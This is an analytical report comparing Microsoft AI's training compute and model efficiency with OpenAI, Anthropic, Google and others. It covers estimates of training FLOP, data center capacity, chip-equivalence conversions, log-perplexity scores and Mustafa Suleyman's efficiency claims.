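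When a lab doesn't publish its training compute, others can still estimate it. If the lab reveals its chips and the length of the run, they can calculate compute from those and a guess at utilization. If the lab reveals nothing, Epoch AI sometimes uses the model's test scores to estimate how much compute it would normally have needed. Epoch used this method to estimate that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and labeled the figure "low-precision". The method is especially unsuited to comparing labs whose methods differ in efficiency, because it overestimates the compute of a lab that gets better scores from the same amount.

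A newer model doesn't necessarily take more computing to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI released GPT-5 under market pressure instead of taking the time to scale up its training further. Over the same period, OpenAI's annual spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, so its total computing probably still grew.

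The closest thing to a compute figure for Anthropic and Google is a comment on the forum LessWrong, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*. It estimates that the largest models up to late 2025 used 10 to 25 times the pre-training compute of the original GPT-4, and names Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as likely examples of notably larger models. Epoch AI considers GPT-4 similar in compute to Claude 3 Opus, so the comment implies about 1.6 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. This range is rough because it comes from multiplying one commenter's judgment by a low-precision estimate.

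Of the training runs for which Epoch AI had a figure in July 2026, the largest was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI isn't one of the three labs, but the run gives an idea of what was possible a year before MAI-Base-2.

| Model | Training FLOP | Multiple of MAI-Base-2 | Date of the figure | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | 2.4 × 10^25, pre-training only | 1 | October 2026 | Calculation from published figures |
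| Base model of GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | About 10^26, no error range | 4 | October 2026 | Statement by a rival, Suleyman |
| Largest models up to late 2025, probably including Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.6 to 4 × 10^26 | 7 to 17 | Undated | Forum comment, combined with an outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (SpaceXAI) | About 5 × 10^26 | 21 | July 2026 | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |

The comparison with Grok 4 is a little unfair to Microsoft, because Epoch's definition of training compute also includes training done after pre-training. If MAI followed MAI-Base-2 with reinforcement learning on 9,500 GPUs for 100 days at 20 percent utilization, a very generous allowance, that would add about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 would still have used nearly eight times MAI's combined total.

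### Converting between GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

Sites are easier to compare because they are visible in satellite images, but not all the chips inside are Nvidia's. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and Amazon designs Trainium chips. Anthropic uses both, as well as Nvidia GPUs.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip into H100 equivalents using its peak 8-bit speed without sparsity. For the H100, that speed is 1,979 teraFLOPS, twice its 16-bit speed. A GB200 equals 2.53 H100s by this method, close to the 2.5 given by 16-bit speeds. Google's recent TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, nearly as many as a GB200.

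Amazon's Trainium2 is much slower, at 1,299 teraFLOPS. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon had about 700,000 of them at the campus it built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The conversion goes like this:

1,299 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.656 H100s per Trainium2

700,000 × 0.656 ≈ 460,000 H100-equivalents

460,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 184,000 GB200s

Epoch gives 470,000 H100-equivalents, and the difference is probably due to rounding. So the campus had about 11 times the peak speed of the 16,000 GB200s that trained MAI-Base-2, although it had 44 times as many chips.

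Companies often report gigawatts instead of chips, but the computing power of a gigawatt also depends on the type of chip. Epoch assumes 871 watts for a Trainium2 and 2,090 for a GB200, including the networking and other equipment around each chip. The 700,000 Trainium2s would draw about 610 megawatts, compared with 385 for GB200s with the same total speed. A gigawatt of GB200s has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, and a gigawatt of Trainium2s that of about 750,000. A gigawatt would power slightly fewer than 750,000 actual H100s.

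The comparison also depends on whether the power figures include cooling. A Louisiana campus that Anthropic will use draws 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Treating the larger figure as computing power would overestimate the number of chips by about a third.

An H100-equivalent measures only peak speed. Epoch AI says that chips also differ in memory size, memory speed and software reliability. It considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. But labs also differ in utilization, and the leading ones don't publish theirs.

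### The largest sites

By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers. The table lists the five largest of these by computing speed, along with MAI's largest known training cluster. The power figures are capacities for computing equipment in operation. Average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

| Site and owner | Users | Power | H100-equivalents | Date | Kind of source |
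|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | SpaceXAI, in part Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | November 2026 | Outside estimate |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | November 2026 | Outside estimate |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | November 2026 | Outside estimate |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | November 2026 | Outside estimate |
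| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | November 2026 | Outside estimate |
| Cluster for MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | MAI | About 30 MW | 40,000 | August to September 2026 | Calculation from the published chip count |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing speed, mostly because of its slower Amazon chips.

A site here may not be a single cluster, because Epoch generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center and says they "may or may not be networked together". The table therefore gives the most computing power that one training run could use at each site, and the real limit could be much lower.

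**OpenAI.** Abilene is the first and largest site of Stargate, the $500 billion data center project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The site grew quickly in 2026. Stewart and Cottier (2026) found in *OpenAI Stargate* that only 0.3 gigawatts were operating there in April. Crusoe, the site's developer, has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200. If each GPU counts as 2.53 H100s, the estimate for November equals about eight such buildings.

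The later sites are much less certain. Work was under way at six more US sites in April, and Stewart and Cottier projected that Stargate as a whole would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, and that political opposition and financing could delay the other sites.

**Anthropic.** New Carlisle's computing speed grew from 470,000 to 818,000 H100-equivalents during 2026. Anthropic probably also uses most or all of an Amazon site in Mississippi, which has about 200,000. In the spring it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, which has around 300,000. It also agreed to rent part of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, but the size of that part isn't public.

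Google supplies Anthropic with TPUs as well, but there is no good figure for how many are running at any one site. The Louisiana campus, which will also use TPUs, should start up in the second quarter of 2027.

Epoch estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. None of Google's own sites is among Epoch's top five, so the largest one Epoch knows of has fewer than 769,000. Unless Epoch has missed a larger site, Google must have divided its chips among at least five sites. It may be able to spread one training run over several of them, in which case the size of its largest site understates the computing power it can use for a single run.

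Microsoft's Atlanta site is 6 percent smaller than New Carlisle and 25 percent smaller than Abilene. Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* lists it among the sites that have held the record for computing speed, a record that has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cottier expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so Microsoft's largest sites are unlikely to fall far behind before then. Microsoft's Wisconsin site could overtake Atlanta in February 2027 if Epoch's date for the second building is right. But eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that a second facility next to the first is due only in 2028. If that is the same building, Atlanta will remain Microsoft's largest site for all of 2027.

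All these sites could support far larger training runs than any in the table of models. At MAI-Base-2's average efficiency of 18 percent of peak, all of Abilene could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, nearly 60 times the amount used to train MAI-Base-2. Atlanta could perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in the same period.

Extrapolating from past growth, a popular shortcut, probably overestimates the compute used to train models that are already out. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, would give nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest run of October 2026, over 150 times MAI-Base-2. But even at 30 percent utilization, a run of that size would occupy all of Abilene for about 140 days, and Abilene was much smaller than it is now for most of 2026.

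Large sites also tend to open late. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers as massive gigawatt projects*, reports that delays have sent both labs looking for stopgap facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet current demand. MAI-Base-2's cluster, the largest MAI is known to have trained on, drew roughly that much.

### All the computing a company controls

A company's total can count either the chips it owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chips in use, including for research, training and inference. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI lab), Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, but not MAI.

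OpenAI's figure is the best of them because OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power to chips, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix of GPUs Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. It divides each type's share of the power by the watts per chip, then converts the counts to H100-equivalents and adds them up, which gives 1.74 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

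The figure for Anthropic comes from a less neutral source, a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if Anthropic pays less for Google's and Amazon's chips. Epoch therefore widens its error range.

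Google DeepMind's figure involves the most guessing. Epoch starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned and takes 69 percent of them to be running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its AI computing goes to Google Cloud, a business that rents out chips and also runs Google's Gemini models for companies. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work and models account for 35 percent of the Cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall:

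3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

| Company | Computing | Date | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, used | 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million) | End of 2025 | Outside estimate from power the company disclosed |
| Google DeepMind, used | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | End of 2025 | Outside estimate, with guessed shares |
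| Anthropic, used | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | End of 2025 | Outside estimate from a rival's memo |
| MAI, used | Not published | | |
| Google, owned | About 5 million | End of 2025 | Outside estimate |
| Microsoft, owned | Just under 3.5 million | End of 2025 | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, used | 5 to 6 gigawatts each | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outside forecasts relayed by Epoch AI |

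The figures for the end of 2025 are badly out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two fastest-growing labs. Epoch expects their H100-equivalents to roughly quadruple in 2026, to about 7 million for OpenAI and nearly 5 million for Anthropic, if the forecasts in the last row are right.

Anthropic's spending gives this some support. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. At $1.30 to $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, about what Epoch uses for large contracts in 2024 and 2025, that would pay for 2.3 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents running continuously. Prices have risen since, so the lower end is more likely.

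Google has been adding chips quickly too. Broadcom helps Google make its TPUs, and according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing capacity of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Anthropic is also buying TPUs, so not all of those are for Google.

The announced totals are larger still, but they are plans for chips that mostly don't exist yet. OpenAI's internal forecast for its 2027 capacity is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and the company plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that Anthropic signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the eleven months to September 2026, including 11 gigawatts with Amazon and Google. Parekh cites one projection that Anthropic will have 9.5 gigawatts in 2027.

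### Why Microsoft's total is a poor guide to MAI

Microsoft's 3.5 million H100-equivalents are twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But some chips are counted in both numbers, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft.

SemiAnalysis found that from early 2023 to mid-2024, Microsoft leased far more data center capacity than all the other large cloud companies combined, mainly because of OpenAI.

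If about 70 percent of Microsoft's chips were running, as Epoch assumes for Google's, Microsoft had around 2.4 million H100-equivalents in use. The share of OpenAI's computing that Microsoft supplied isn't public, but half would be about 0.9 million. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own Azure customers, on chips that probably aren't in OpenAI's total. Epoch thinks these chips could equal about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, or another 0.4 million. By this rough calculation, about 1.1 million would be left for every other Azure customer, Copilot and MAI together.

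The calculation leaves out chips that Microsoft rents from others. In early 2026, one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 45 percent of CoreWeave's $2 billion in quarterly revenue. At long-term prices from 2025, that share would pay for around 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of them may serve MAI, but Microsoft could also be passing them on to its own customers.

Newer contracts also commit Microsoft to supplying computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three labs it hopes to catch up with. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts about $300 billion in contracts in which Microsoft sells computing, mostly OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, and $70.9 billion in which it buys computing. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $30 billion on about a gigawatt of Azure capacity, roughly 30 times the power of the cluster that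 trained MAI-Base-2.

A company that rents chips can have more computing for training than the company that owns them, because a long-term lease gives the renter control and the owner can't take the chips back for its own lab. OpenAI put about half of its computing into research and training in 2025. By the end of that year, that half was about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 22 times the MAI-Base-2 cluster, although OpenAI owned hardly any of those chips.

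Microsoft could reserve more of its new chips for MAI, but it would give up revenue by doing so. eWeek reports that Microsoft added another gigawatt of capacity in the quarter before its July 2026 earnings call, that the new Azure capacity quickly brought in money, and that demand still exceeded supply. MAI-Base-2's cluster would use only about 3 percent of that gigawatt, so Microsoft could have built MAI a much larger cluster from that quarter's additions if it had been willing to turn customers away.

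There is some evidence that Microsoft puts its own products first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reports that Copilot gets chips before Azure customers do. That doesn't necessarily help MAI train models, because Copilot needs the chips for inference. TechRadar's *Microsoft just got its hands on 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips* describes nearly the opposite policy, in which Microsoft rents outside capacity for its own AI work and reserves its own data centers for paying customers. If both reports are right, MAI's best chance of getting a lot more chips may be in rented data centers.

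Google faces the same conflict but seems to have settled it more in favor of its lab. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's research and models get 32 to 67 percent of Google's running chips. The same share of Microsoft's would be 0.8 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch presumes that the labs inside Google and Meta use much more computing than Microsoft's, though in its May newsletter it said it knew little about Microsoft's internal effort and thought it could be "quite compute-rich". That is hard to believe for the first half of 2026, because Suleyman had complained of a shortage a month before the newsletter.

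### The ranking and the gap

The order of the four companies depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Order |
|---|---|
| Chips owned, end of 2025 | Google, Microsoft, with OpenAI and Anthropic far behind |
| Computing used by the lab, end of 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind about level, then Anthropic, then probably MAI |
| Largest site by computing speed, November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, with Google probably fourth |
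| Largest site by power, November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, with Google probably fourth |
| Signed contracts to buy computing, November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Largest known training run | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in an unknown order, then MAI |

Microsoft does best on ownership, the measure with the least bearing on what MAI can train.

Competitors' largest training runs used somewhere between 4 and 20 times as much compute as Microsoft's largest. The low estimate is Suleyman's comparison with OpenAI, and he had a reason to keep OpenAI's figure small enough to be believable but large enough to make his team look efficient. The high estimate comes from a comparison with Grok 4. Grok 4 was over a year old by late 2026, so the gap to the best models of that time could be more than 20 times.

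Anthropic's largest site is 1.1 times as large as Microsoft's Atlanta site and OpenAI's is 1.3 times as large, so the gap is small if MAI can use all of Atlanta. The same two sites are 20 and 25 times as large as the cluster MAI used for MAI-Base-2, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because neither rival is likely to give a whole site to one training run.

We can estimate only an upper limit for the gap in total computing power. By the end of 2025, MAI had used 15,000 H100s and had a GB200 cluster, probably of at least 8,192 GPUs, for a total of about 35,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google range from 24 to 72 times that. MAI surely had other chips for experiments and inference, so the real gap was smaller, but by an unknown amount.

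Several of the available figures are too weak to support this comparison. Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't separate a lab's efficiency from its size, and extending the fivefold trend gives training runs larger than the known sites could plausibly have performed. There is no usable estimate of the size of Google's largest site. The estimate of DeepMind's total compute is good enough to put it in the same class as OpenAI, but not to determine which was ahead.

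Announced gigawatts aren't comparable to chips in operation. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, while most of OpenAI's have no disclosed cancellation terms. But 龙 notes that either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $45 billion, on 90 days' notice.

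## Whether better methods make up for less computing

Suleyman says MAI needs less computing than its rivals. On 15 October 2026, the day Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, he told employees that the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 凤凰网. Rivals' largest runs are estimated to use 4 to 20 times as much computing as MAI's, so a fourfold advantage in efficiency would make up for the gap only at the low end of that range.

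### The comparison with OpenAI

The claim implies that OpenAI's run took about 10^26 FLOP. Suleyman is better placed to know this than most people outside OpenAI. He said the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models, including the one behind GPT-5.6, code-named Spud. He didn't publish that information, and OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

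Even if the ratio is right, it may overstate how many chips MAI saved. MAI-Base-2's training run averaged about 18 percent of its chips' peak speed. If OpenAI's run averaged 36 percent on similar chips, it took only twice as many GPU-hours as MAI's, despite using four times the FLOP.

The part of the claim about quality became easier to check in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for the company's base models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also proposed that all developers use the same measure, log-perplexity. Log-perplexity, also called loss, shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower scores are better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came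 next. A model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69.

Suleyman replied the same day with scores for MAI's models on OpenAI's test set, which OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use. The table takes his scores from Faisal's *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (2026) and OpenAI's from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score back into a probability.

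| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |

Suleyman said that MAI-Base-2's result of 0.819 put it "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a weaker claim than he had made to employees five weeks earlier. He would likely have said so if MAI-Base-2 had beaten Sol's base model on this test, so it probably scored about the same or slightly worse. It may still have done better than Sol's base model on the private tests he described in October.

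The scores are comparable only if both companies divide text into the same tokens, since longer tokens are harder to guess. Suleyman says they do, and Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Base-1 used one of OpenAI's published tokenizers (the software that divides the text), even though in-house versions had given somewhat better results. The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable, because GPT-4 used an older tokenizer and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

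A small difference in these scores can correspond to a large difference in computing. MAI-Base-2 improved on MAI-Base-1 by 0.059 with three to four times the FLOP and better methods. OpenAI's model, at 0.76, is ahead of MAI-Base-2 by the same amount. To catch up through more computing alone, MAI would probably need at least another three- to fourfold increase, to about 0.7 to 1 × 10^26 FLOP. It could need more because better methods contributed to the earlier improvement and additional computing brings smaller and smaller gains.

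### How MAI measures efficiency

MAI looks for better methods with its ladder of test models. Each model in a given experiment gets the same number of tokens per active parameter, so the only planned differences are size and the change under test. MAI then measures their prediction errors on held-out text in several categories, such as code, math and languages other than English, and fits a curve to the results:

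L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the prediction error and C is the computing used for training. E is the error that would remain however much computing was used, because some of any text is unpredictable. A scales the error above E, and α sets how quickly the error falls as computing grows.

MAI uses the curve to convert an improvement in prediction into an amount of computing. Its "efficiency gain" is the computing the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's score, divided by the computing the new recipe used. A value of 2 means the old recipe would need twice as much.

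As a made-up example, suppose α is 0.1, E is 1, and the old recipe scores 2.0 at 10^22 FLOP. Ten times the computing multiplies the part of the score above the floor, E, by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, so the old recipe scores 1.79 at 10^23 FLOP. A new recipe scores 1.75 with the same computing. For the old recipe to reach 1.75, the part above the floor has to shrink to 0.75, which takes 10^22 × 0.75^(−10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The efficiency gain is therefore 1.8, although the scores at 10^23 FLOP differ by only 0.04.

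When a change helps at several sizes, MAI adds it to the recipe and measures the next change against the new version, so modest gains can compound. Ten gains of 15 percent each would together produce a roughly fourfold gain, if they didn't overlap.

MAI also calculates the gain in training time, and the two results can point in opposite directions. MAI-Base-1 alternates layers that contain experts with ordinary layers. MAI compared this layout with two versions that had experts in every layer. In both, each token uses 8 of 384 experts, but in one version every token shares one of those eight. The averages across all text categories were:

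| Experts in every layer | Efficiency gain in FLOP | Efficiency gain in time | Extra time to match the alternating layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared expert | 0.94 | 0.73 | 37% |
| One shared expert | 1.03 | 0.82 | 22% |

The version with a shared expert was slightly better than MAI's existing alternating layout when measured in FLOP, but it performed only about 80 percent as many operations per second (0.82 divided by 1.03). With the shared expert, a 21-day run would have taken nearly 26 days, and MAI kept the alternating layout for MAI-Base-1.

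MAI switched to experts in every layer for MAI-Base-2, after its faster software for those layers had probably removed most of the time penalty. The hours a method saves therefore depend on the software and chips in use, and a method that saves FLOP can be useless until the software runs it fast enough.

Gains measured on small models may not hold for large ones. Microsoft AI (MAI) warns that the benefits of new designs and data often shrink as computing increases, so it tests them at several sizes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) says that many methods instead help little or even hurt in small runs and become more valuable in large ones, so small tests could lead a lab to reject them. MAI's tests also use 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, far fewer than its real runs (MAI-Base-2 used 625). The lower ratio is close to the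 one that gives the best score for a fixed amount of computing, but a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run afterward.

### The comparison with DeepSeek

Suleyman also told employees that MAI's new model needed only one-twelfth as much computing as a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models for anyone to use. This can't be true of training, because training MAI-Base-2 took more computing than training DeepSeek's model.

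The size of DeepSeek's run follows from a claim by a third lab. Magic says it matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base with about 50 times fewer FLOP, and that this was around half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, all of them active, and trained on 300 billion tokens:

GPT-3: 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base: 50 × ½ × 3.2 × 10^23 ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

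MAI-Base-2 took about three times as much computing as this estimate for DeepSeek. It would have taken one-twelfth as much only if DeepSeek had used 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, 36 times the estimate. Magic's numbers are rounded, but by far less than that.

Microsoft's public wording makes more sense. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft described MAI-Base-2 as 4 to 12 times more FLOP-efficient in pre-training than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. MAI most likely tested DeepSeek's finished model and found the point on its own curve with the same score. That point would be a run of 0.7 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1/36 to 1/12 of MAI-Base-2's training compute. The largest test model on MAI-Base-1's ladder takes about that much compute to train, so MAI could have confirmed the result with a real model.

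The range is wide because the result depends on the text used for the test. Magic's advantage over the same DeepSeek model was 21-fold on math papers, 48-fold on private computer code and 127-fold on worked solutions to math problems. Suleyman told employees only the top figure in Microsoft's range.

By its own measurements, Magic, a small lab with far fewer chips than Microsoft, has beaten DeepSeek's efficiency by more than MAI has. Beating DeepSeek's recipe is therefore weak evidence that MAI is ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose methods are secret.

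The two claims are at least consistent with each other. If MAI is 4 to 12 times as efficient as DeepSeek and four times as efficient as OpenAI was with Spud, then OpenAI was one to three times as efficient as DeepSeek. That seems plausible for a leading lab, although the comparisons used different tests.

### Why a good prediction score may not be enough

A low prediction error on chosen text doesn't guarantee a useful model. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), so a lab can do better on it by training on more code, without improving at law or medicine. The test set is also small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of the measurement (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,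 2026).

The argument for the measure is that it has worked so far. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Raschka is struck by how well the scores still match his impression of the models' quality in practice. The scores are also hard to dismiss as marketing, because MAI did not write the test and OpenAI could contradict a false result.

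A more serious problem for Microsoft is that pre-training is a shrinking part of developing a model. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and other later training, and log-perplexity doesn't measure that progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's models. MAI-Base-1 predicts text a little better than GPT-4's base model did, but MAI-Thinking-1 is clearly more than a little better than GPT-4.

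In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pre-training. He studied reasoning models whose parameters are public, using their scores on a broad index of benchmarks. With the quality of the base model held constant, scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. This suggests that around half of progress comes from outside pre-training if closed models are similar, though Ivanov doubts that can be assumed.

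With a base model about as good as Spud and six more months of public research on reinforcement learning, MAI might produce a model better than GPT-5.6. But it would need good training tasks and a lot of GPUs, and Suleyman's quarter doesn't cover either. Generating attempts also takes about 2.3 times as many operations per token as it did with the smaller MAI-Base-1.

### How fast rivals are improving

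MAI-Base-2 matched an older OpenAI model, Spud. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, dates Spud to about March 2026, six months before MAI finished pre-training MAI-Base-2. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as the product of two years of research. gw estimates that OpenAI needed only another five or six months to get from Spud to the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was therefore training that base model at around the same time as MAI was training MAI-Base-2.

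Cotra and Denain find that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. At the newer rate, the gap of 0.059 between MAI-Base-2 and OpenAI's model at 0.76 equals four and a half months of progress. That is longer than the two or three months Suleyman mentioned in December, though he was talking about finished models.

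MAI has kept up with this pace, if two models are enough to judge by. It announced MAI-Base-1 in June and MAI-Base-2 about four and a half months later, in October, with an improvement of 0.059. The comparison slightly favors MAI, because it announced MAI-Base-2 soon after pre-training, whereas Cotra and Denain date OpenAI's models by their release.

It's unclear how much of OpenAI's acceleration came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. gw suspects that both contributed, and that OpenAI solved problems that had kept it from scaling up, applied two years of accumulated research, and had plenty of unused computing power for bigger runs. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training FLOP, which would settle the question and directly test Suleyman's figure of a quarter.

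*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these make a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. At that rate, the six months between Spud and MAI-Base-2 would account for a factor of about 1.4. To reach a factor of four, MAI would still have to be nearly three times as efficient as OpenAI for other reasons. This is possible, but the experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different.

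The large share that came from data could help a lead last longer, because a lab can keep its data private more easily than a clever design, which engineers can take to their next job. MAI built its training data in-house and excluded AI-generated text from pre-training, which may explain some of its advantage over DeepSeek. But other labs can improve their data too, and some have been improving their recipes. Magic estimates that Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, is 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as that same predecessor.

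A leading lab that adopts equally good methods gets the same benefit with more computing power. Better methods can make up for MAI's smaller runs only while they stay ahead of other labs' methods by about as much as MAI's computing power is behind.

### How MAI's finished models perform

When MAI-Thinking-1 came out in June 2026, it was roughly as good as Anthropic's mid-sized model. In its technical report, Microsoft AI described it as "competitive with Sonnet 4.6" on a wide range of benchmarks and among the strongest models of its size. It scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, a difficult math contest for American high school students, and 94.5 percent on the 2026 contest. It scored 87.7 percent on programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can make changes to real software projects.

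On the launch page, Microsoft AI says its results table shows MAI-Thinking-1 ahead of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on most of the tests. The table covers only math, science and coding, the areas for which MAI had trained two of its three specialist models, so the technical report's more modest claim is the better guide to the model as a whole.

In November, Microsoft promoted a newer coding model, MAI Code 2, as delivering 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5 percent of the cost. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, found a "cliff" in its results on SWE-Atlas, a different coding benchmark, so the 96 percent doesn't seem to hold for all programming. The 5 percent refers to the price of using the model, which depends on its size and each company's profit margin, so it is little evidence of how efficiently MAI trains.

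Opus 5.5 was also not the best model available. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models by their combined results on many tests. On 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Opus 5.5 with 59. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also moved on from GPT-5.6 Sol, which Suleyman used for comparison in October, to GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57.

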